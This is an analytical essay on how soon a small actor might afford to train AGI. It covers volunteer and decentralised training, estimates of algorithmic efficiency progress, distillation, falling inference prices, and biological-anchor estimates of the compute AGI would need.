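A web page would be the easiest way to recruit volunteers, since they would have nothing to install. The page can use a visitor's graphics chip through WebGPU, but for safety the browser first checks each batch of work and forwards it to a separate process, which runs it on the chip. To read back a result, the page must wait for the chip to finish its queued work. *GPU-Resident Speculative Decoding for In-Browser LLM Inference with WebGPU* (2026) describes these delays and ways to reduce them.

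That work concerns running models, and browsers can already run models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training takes far more memory. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter fits in 4 gigabytes, but training it in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes. This is because the program also stores a correction and two running averages for each parameter.

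Volunteers have trained neural networks in browsers for years, on a small scale. Morell, Camero and Alba (2019), in *JSDoop and TensorFlow.js*, split the training of a network among up to 32 volunteers, who only had to open a web page. *DistML.js* (2024) describes a similar system in which 16 browsers working together trained a model faster. Both showed that the idea works, but neither trained a model close to the size of a modern language model.

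It is unclear how large a language model anyone has trained in a browser. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes one public example, a teaching tool called the Little Language Machine. Its smallest model has 2 million parameters, processes text one character at a time and needs 0.24 gigabytes of memory, so students can train it on a cheap laptop. Pluralis-8B has over 4,000 times as many parameters.

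Short visits would be a serious problem for anything bigger. If a visitor's laptop performs 10^12 useful FLOP/s and the page stays open for ten minutes, the visit supplies 6 × 10^14 FLOP. About 800 such visits would equal one dollar's worth of rented computing, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1.7 billion visits. Uploading uncompressed corrections at 60 megabits a second for a model with a billion parameters would also take nine of the ten minutes.

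Compression could shorten the upload to a few seconds, but a new machine also has to catch up with a model that keeps changing. In Pluralis-8B, it typically took 500 steps, or nearly seven hours, before a new machine's work fully counted. Most visitors would have closed the tab by then. Browsers seem better suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, where a closed tab loses only one attempt, but the model would have to be small enough to run on a visitor's computer.

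### How much computing volunteers could supply

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training a leading model over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that organisers were unlikely to gather enough machines this decade. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones, but their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years (Epoch estimates five and a half).

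Growth has since fallen far behind that trend. Epoch put the largest runs at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another year of twentyfold growth would have produced one of about 10^25. A year later, the largest run whose total compute is known is still Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch made its forecast. The gap has probably widened, though one slow year doesn't prove that growth has ended.

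To judge how far decentralised training could grow, Epoch looked at Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate the movement of proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A training run at that speed for 100 days would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $44 million and similar in scale to the runs for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The comparison favours decentralised training, because simulating proteins requires much less communication between machines than training a model does. If the sixfold loss for 10,000 machines applied here, the run would only match a conventional one of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for which a small actor could rent the computing for $7 million.

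Bitcoin suggests a higher limit, because it pays people for the use of their machines. Its network has about $30 billion worth of equipment. That equipment can't train AI models, but the same money would pay for a gigawatt data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From the two comparisons, Epoch concludes that decentralised runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. If they grew twentyfold a year, though, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

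Enough chips exist in principle. Epoch counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and the largest data centre then held less than 2% of them. But most belong to companies that can earn money by using or renting them out, so an organiser would have to pay the owners or give them another reason to take part.

### Whether the organiser is still a small actor

By the definition used here, an organiser without its own data centre is a small actor even if thousands of people lend it machines. Pluralis had raised $7.6 million by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*), less than the largest of the three budgets. Its contributors then supplied computing that it didn't have to buy. An individual with a popular cause could in principle do the same, but would first need software that keeps a run going as machines join and leave.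 Cruz's team carried out over 700 test runs before Orion-100B.

Covenant-72B is a weaker example of a small actor. Its organiser could work with little money because Bittensor paid the participants in cryptocurrency. Each participant controlled a machine that costs about $1,200 a day to rent, and the money ultimately came from people who bought the currency. This is closer to raising a million dollars from investors than to training a model on a hobbyist's savings, and it would be harder to repeat at 100 times the size.

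The organiser also gives up some control. Every participant in Covenant-72B held the complete model, and Covenant AI published it for anyone to download. If the result had been AGI, at least 70 participants could have had it as soon as the organiser did. Pluralis' design gives each contributor only one group of layers, but Pluralis itself had machines in every group and kept saved copies, so it could assemble the whole model. Contributors to a run like that would have to trust the organiser with whatever they helped to build.

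For governments, it may matter more that no single site has to be large. Epoch AI warns that decentralised training limits any rule that depends on watching big data centres. Twenty machines with eight chips each, in different countries, would be easy to overlook. Covenant AI didn't try to hide its machines and recorded the contributions on a public blockchain, but a group that already had the machines wouldn't need to advertise for volunteers.

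## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Cheaper chips and volunteers' machines lower the price of a FLOP, while better methods reduce the number of FLOP a model needs. Most of the waiting times so far are based on the assumption that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. That is close to a well-known 2024 estimate, but later estimates range from almost no progress to a 300-fold cut each year. Some of the savings may appear only in very large training runs.

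### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach a certain score divided by the compute a new method needs. A method that reaches the score with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24 has a gain of four, and cuts the cost of the run from $2.1 million to about $520,000. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the model's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters and, in most studies, the choice of training text.

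Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the estimate that most forecasts use. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of test text. They started from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unavoidable loss, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. To represent progress, they treated a model from year Y as if it had more parameters and more text than it really did:

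N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting results left out of the fitting. They estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold cut each year. The uncertainty range is about 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly cut of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Over the whole period, the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold. Even so, they found that growth in compute improved models more than better methods did.

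### Why later estimates differ

Anson Ho, who led that study, reviewed the later work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The estimates he reviewed ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

The guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, while Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, mainly by teaching models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost more to run.

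The data are also poor. An estimate needs each model's training compute, ability and release date, but developers often keep the compute secret, and a test stops being useful once most models score near the top. A common approach is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With only a handful of models on each line, this has produced figures as implausible as a 30,000-fold fall per year.

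Fitting a formula, as Ho and colleagues did, uses more of the data but requires stronger assumptions. They assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could seriously distort the result, because developers with more compute may also have better methods. Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, which would turn a 2.7-fold annual gain into one of about 12%.

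Direct comparisons between models suggest a faster decline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the knowledge test MMLU, which implies that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

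A tenfold annual gain would be surprising if it came only from better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the improvement comes from better training data. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add material written by other models for training. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed, which fits Millidge's view.

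### Old and new methods side by side

Published models differ in too many ways to show which changes mattered, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs themselves for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

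| Component | What it does | Change tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | Rescaling before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Sets how far each parameter moves after an error | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token stands in a passage | Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
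| Activation function | Lets a layer do more than add and multiply its inputs | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the steps during training | Three common schedules compared | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains from four of the post-2017 changes predicts that a model without them would need 3.55 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would probably run worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

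They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. At this small scale, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three things they hadn't tested: mixture-of-experts designs (twofold), better data (threefold) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6-fold). The total was:

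7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That is about 1.5-fold a year over eleven years. The 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues found is 290 times as large as the small-scale gains.

### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They used the same web text for both and tuned the size of the training steps separately for each. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, so a hobbyist could afford to repeat them. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they fitted these curves:

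transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so the transformer's advantage is larger at lower losses. To reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. If the curves continue beyond the sizes tested, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of typical notable models in 2017. The smaller changes made since 2017 had almost no effect on how fast loss falls with compute, so they help small and large training runs about equally.

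Another gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on a bigger model. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. With the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a run of 10^23 FLOP looks very different under the two rules:

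| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 220 billion | 75 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion |

The Chinchilla version reaches the same loss with about a seventh of the compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical size of a notable model's training run in 2023, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

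They estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain for a run of that size, and that everything else gave a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three gains gives a total of about 3,400-fold (they report 3,360), or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this total, measured logarithmically. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped the largest developers much more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, they think methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

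### How much the small experiments can show

The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. None of the LSTMs used more than about 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues extend the LSTM curve more than 100,000-fold. Small errors in the slope therefore have a large effect. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discussed in February, extended the curves to 10^23 FLOP and found a gain of over 20,000-fold.

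The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve and shrink the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and they tested no methods from after 2023. The small-scale gains are therefore fairly well established for the components they tested, but the claim that most progress depends on scale is much less certain.

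If the claim is right, a small actor who wants to match a past run of 10^27 FLOP still benefits from the gain at that scale, which could be very large. But part of the measured annual progress came from developers using the same methods in bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. Growth that comes only from bigger runs doesn't reduce the compute a small actor needs to reach a fixed target, which only new methods or better data can do.

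Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how scale could hold progress back. Let A be the quality of the methods, T the training compute and C the model's capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Raising T to 100 instead increases capability to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Under this model, a small actor could have the best methods and gain nothing from them.

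But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that methods may have favoured large runs because compute was growing. Researchers who expected more compute every year had reason to look for methods that would help at the next size up, and could soon test them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A small actor always has reason to do the same. The paper raises this only as a possibility and doesn't estimate how fast such research would progress. If the research succeeded, though, slow past improvement at small scale would be a poor guide to future improvement.

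### Catching up by copying

The first developer to reach a new capability has to work out how. Later developers already know it is possible and can often learn from the first model, so the compute they need may fall faster than the leaders' own methods improve.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of AI tests, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score. That compute fell 16-fold a year at the median and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a fall of roughly 40-fold a year.

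Several factors push the estimate up. The method picks the most efficient models, so a model whose compute is underestimated can set the trend. It also counts wasteful first attempts. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but methods can hardly have improved much in that time. Newer models also do more reasoning when they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use, and developers may have trained them for the kinds of test in the index.

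Followers can also save compute by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. These outputs can be worked solutions or the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible next token, and the new model learns more per token from either than from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT.

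Nobody knows how much of the followers' progress comes from copying. Some researchers excluded models they knew were distilled or trained on large amounts of model-written text. They still found that the compute needed for a given capability fell rapidly, so copying is probably not the whole explanation. However, developers don't always reveal what they trained on, so some of these models may have stayed in the data.

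Copying an ability requires access to a model that already has it. A thirtyfold saving like DistilBERT's would cut the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run from $2.1 billion to about $69 million, but only after someone else had built the AGI and let others use it. BERT is also a small model from 2018, and nobody has shown that a copy of an AGI could keep nearly all its abilities at a similar saving. The fastest catch-up rates are therefore weak evidence of how soon a small actor could train the first AGI.

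### Falling prices for using AI

Much of the excitement about cheap AI is about the price of using models that someone else has trained. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given test score falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. In the full report, Roodman bases the 13-fold rate on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

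The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors offer it too. Part of the early fall would then come from shrinking profit margins, which don't make training cheaper. One reader objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of today's prices may be below cost.

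Developers can use more compute in training to make a model that needs less compute to run. They can do this by training a smaller model on much more text, because the compute needed to run a model depends mainly on how many parameters it uses for each token. Qwen3-8B took over five times as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it has 8 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, so it needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic to process each token.

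*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much better methods reduce the price of using a model. For leading models, the price of a given test performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Among open models, where competition leaves less room for large profit margins, the fall was about threefold a year after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. This is close to the 2024 estimate for training but doesn't confirm it, because it measures savings in using models, not in training them.

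Cheap use still matters to a small actor who only wants access to a capable model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But a developer had already paid to train those models. The price of using a model gives no reason to expect training costs to fall 13-fold a year, the rate at which a $2.1 billion run would cost $10 million after only about two years.

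### From $2.1 billion to $10 million

Suppose that a developer reaches some capability with a run of 10^27 FLOP, at a cost of $2.1 billion. For a small actor to match it with $10 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of about 208. If methods cut the compute needed by a factor a each year, and a dollar buys h times as much compute each year, the wait is:

t = ln(208) / ln(a × h)

| Annual gain from methods (a) | Annual gain in compute per dollar (h) | Wait |
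|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 1 (no change) | 4.9 years |
| 1.3 | 1.49 | 8 years |
| 1.3 | 1 (no change) | 20 years |
| 10 | 1.49 | 2 years |

The 3.6-year wait depends on methods continuing to improve a little faster than Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012–2023, and on renters getting the full 49% annual improvement in chips seen recently. By then, the small actor would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Better methods would have cut the compute needed fiftyfold, and cheaper hardware would have cut the price of each FLOP about fourfold.

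If the price of renting compute stays flat, the entire 208-fold saving has to come from better methods, which takes 4.9 years at threefold a year. Having no hardware progress therefore adds only about 16 months.

If methods improve only 1.3-fold a year, the wait grows to eight years, and hardware provides most of the saving. If hardware rents also stay flat, the wait is 20 years. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly that 1.3-fold rate for very small runs, so using it here assumes that future progress at 10^27 FLOP will be just as slow. At the other extreme, the two-year wait assumes Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, which includes better data and post-training and may include some copying of stronger models.

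Every row also assumes that the small actor spends all $10 million on one successful run and can use each new method as soon as it appears. If the small actor got only the shared half of a threefold annual gain, in line with the even split that Mertens and colleagues found, its methods would improve about 1.7-fold a year. With chips improving at the recent rate, it would then wait 5.6 years instead of 3.6.

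## How much training compute would AGI need?

The 10^27 FLOP run in these examples is an illustration, and nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. Estimates range from around 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $21,000 at the standard conversion, to 10^41 FLOP, which would cost nearly two billion times the world's annual output.

### What a compute threshold is

People often talk about the compute needed for AGI as a single number. But it depends on how good the available methods are, and on how much computing the finished model can use for each task. The compute threshold is therefore better written as a function:

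T(t, i) = the least training compute with which the methods known at date t can produce an AGI that uses at most i FLOP per task

T can only fall over time, because developers can keep using an old method if a new one is no better. Allowing more inference can lower T but never raise it. If no known method could produce AGI at any scale, T is infinite. Byrnes thinks T is infinite today and will fall to a tiny amount when somebody finds the right algorithm, whereas Yampolskiy thinks it is already finite. A small actor who doesn't know the leaders' secret methods faces a higher threshold than they do.

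Inference matters because a model can make up for some missing training by working longer on each task. A chess program can search more moves ahead. A language model can write many answers and keep the best one, which works especially well when a program can check them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, describes the trade like this:

equivalent training compute = C × ι^(1/m)

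C is the compute actually used in training, and ι is the factor by which the model's inference is multiplied. The exponent m is usually between 1 and 2, and *GATE* uses 2 by default. With m = 2, a model with a tenth of the necessary training compute would need 100 times as much inference on each hard task.

This can make an AGI cheap to train but very expensive to run. Suppose the threshold is 10^27 FLOP and a small actor can afford only $10 million of training, which is 208 times too little. Suppose also that a fully trained AGI would need 10^15 FLOP/s to work at human speed, which costs about $66,000 a year. If m is 1, the undertrained model would cost $14 million a year to run. If m is 2, it would cost $2.8 billion. The small actor might still run it for an hour on an important problem, but couldn't use it as a full-time scientist.

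Most single techniques can use extra inference to replace only a factor of 10 to 100 in training compute, and combining them rarely extends this beyond a few factors of ten. *GATE* allows inference to increase by at most 100,000 times, which substitutes for about a 316-fold increase in training when m is 2. A model whose training falls further short than that can't do the task, however much inference it uses.

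### Estimates from a single brain

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he worked this out from the retina, the part of the brain whose calculations scientists understood best. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI didn't follow. An RTX 4090 gaming card is about eight times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain.

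Moravec's figure is a speed, so it indicates at most how fast a computer must be to run an AGI. One way to estimate training compute from it is to assume, as in the earlier illustration, that training takes as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years (10^9 seconds). Moravec's figure then gives 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $21,000. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP, or $2.1 million. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $42 million.

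Whether a start-up could afford the run therefore depends on which estimate of the brain's speed is right. All three figures also hold only for a method that learns as efficiently as a child does, and nobody has such a method.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to allow for this. Working at Open Philanthropy, she asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, meaning a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She considered six possible answers, each using a different comparison with biology, and gave each a weight. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. A summary by Epoch AI gives these medians:

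| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Useful feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
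| Neural network, long horizon | Useful feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher than Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed multiplied by 32 years. Most of the difference probably allows for machines learning less efficiently than people. Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the lower figures are too low. The first is that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The second is that a low figure would mean the compute used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of being enough for transformative AI, but AlphaStar was not transformative.

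The three neural network anchors together get 65% of the weight. They all use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person takes in during a second. Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thought that matching human speech and reaction times would take between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. From these ranges she chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the model's size.

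H is the horizon length, meaning how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If H is 32 seconds and the model needs about one example per parameter, the total is:

10^16 × 32 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^32 FLOP

Increasing the horizon length H a thousandfold means training takes a thousand times as much compute. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every token, so its horizon is very short. Cotra thought that short-horizon training could automate much of customer service, routine coding and research assistance. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, and feedback on those might take years. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

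By 2022 Cotra expected transformative AI sooner, partly because short-horizon training looked more promising, according to a summary of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that METR's measurements rule out the shortest horizon, because AI models can now do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes the feedback during training. If models trained largely on next-token prediction can do hours of work, that suggests a short training horizon may be enough. This distinction matters to a small actor because the short-horizon estimate of training compute is 100,000 times lower than the long-horizon one.

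For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The anchor's total of 10^41 FLOP, spread over 500 million years, is roughly 6,000 FLOP/s per animal. The estimate is based on the assumption that evolution was a vast search for a brain design and that engineers would have to search just as inefficiently.

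### The estimates in dollars

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model that built on Cotra's and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. According to *GATE*, his median estimate of the compute needed for AGI was 10^36 FLOP. Epoch AI took a similar figure for *GATE* from Cotra's report, 10^36.5 effective FLOP to automate all the tasks in the economy, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Both figures draw on Cotra's work, so they don't independently confirm her estimate. *GATE* counts effective FLOP from the start of 2025 but apparently uses an estimate for 2020 methods without adjusting it.

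The table gives the cost of each estimate at the standard conversion. It also shows how long it would take before $10 million covered that cost, if the estimate applied to today's methods. The faster rate of progress combines the threefold annual gain from methods with the 49% gain in compute per dollar. The slower rate combines a 1.3-fold gain from methods with the same hardware gain.

| Estimate | FLOP | Cost today | Wait at 4.5-fold a year | Wait at 1.9-fold a year |
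|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's brain speed for 30 years | 10^22 | $21,000 | None | None |
| Carlsmith's brain speed for 30 years | 10^24 | $2.1 million | None | None |
| Kurzweil's brain speed for 30 years | 2 × 10^25 | $42 million | 1 year | 2 years |
| Cotra, lifetime | 10^28 | $21 billion | 5 years | 12 years |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^32 | $210 trillion | 11 years | 25 years |
| Cotra, genome | 10^33 | $2.1 quadrillion | 13 years | 29 years |
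| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | $63 quadrillion | 15 years | 34 years |
| Davidson | 10^36 | $2.1 quintillion | 17 years | 39 years |
| *GATE* | 10^36.5 | $6.6 quintillion | 18 years | 41 years |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10^37 | $21 quintillion | 19 years | 43 years |
| Cotra, evolution | 10^41 | $210 sextillion | 25 years | 57 years |

Cotra's anchors describe 2020 methods, so they should be lowered somewhat to account for progress since then. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, six years of progress would have lowered the anchors about 730-fold, which shortens the faster waits by a little over four years. The short-horizon run would then need 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $290 billion today.

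The longer waits may also be too short because progress could run into physical or mathematical limits. *GATE* assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025, and hardware 100,000 times. If software efficiency tripled every year, it would reach its limit in about eight years. After that, only hardware could bring costs down, and the wait for a 10^32 FLOP run would be about 19 years instead of 11. Together the two limits allow costs to fall a billionfold, so $10 million could never pay for a run that takes more than about 5 × 10^33 FLOP with today's methods. Heavy use of inference could raise this ceiling somewhat.

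Epoch AI calls the software limit highly speculative and gives a range of 50-fold to 100-million-fold. It also gives a reason the limit could be much higher. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, so if Davidson's figure for AGI is right, people learn a trillion times more efficiently than today's methods would. The brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but engineers may not work out how to do it.

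### Whether the brain says anything about AGI

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach, including the low estimates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he says the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. The third is essentially the function T, and he thinks we know almost nothing about it.

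Yudkowsky compares the biological anchors to an argument about electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we don't know the details.

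Some of those details suggest that an AGI could need much less computing than a brain. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do huge numbers of things in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second, and some problems take much less computation to solve that way. Yudkowsky also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. This makes him confident that AGI can run on less computing than a brain, but he isn't confident that anyone will soon know how to build it.

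Yudkowsky also objects to Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress steadily halves the compute needed every two to three years. If that had been true in the past, programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, so the threshold T for professional-level Go may have been practically infinite then and low enough to reach ten years later. He expects something similar with AGI, and doubts that its makers will simply run a version of the training Cotra describes that needs less compute.

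Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that the anchors give a soft upper bound on the compute AGI needs and were never meant to pinpoint it. If training a gigantic network would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. The reply quotes Cotra's report, in which she discussed this herself and saw new methods as a reason her estimates might be too high. But she still treated her final probabilities as a rough central estimate, because other obstacles could cause delays.

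Yudkowsky had already replied that the upper bound holds only if the gigantic network would actually become an AGI. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT was a strong candidate for becoming an AGI. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view, though part of the improvement came from adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning to the original approach.

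Alexander thinks Cotra's framework has otherwise held up well. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected about 30% a year, relying mainly on a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By the figures Alexander uses, the true gain was threefold a year. He reports that when John Crox updated the inputs to Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. That date is for the leading developers, whose spending grows every year, so a small actor with a fixed budget would have to wait longer.

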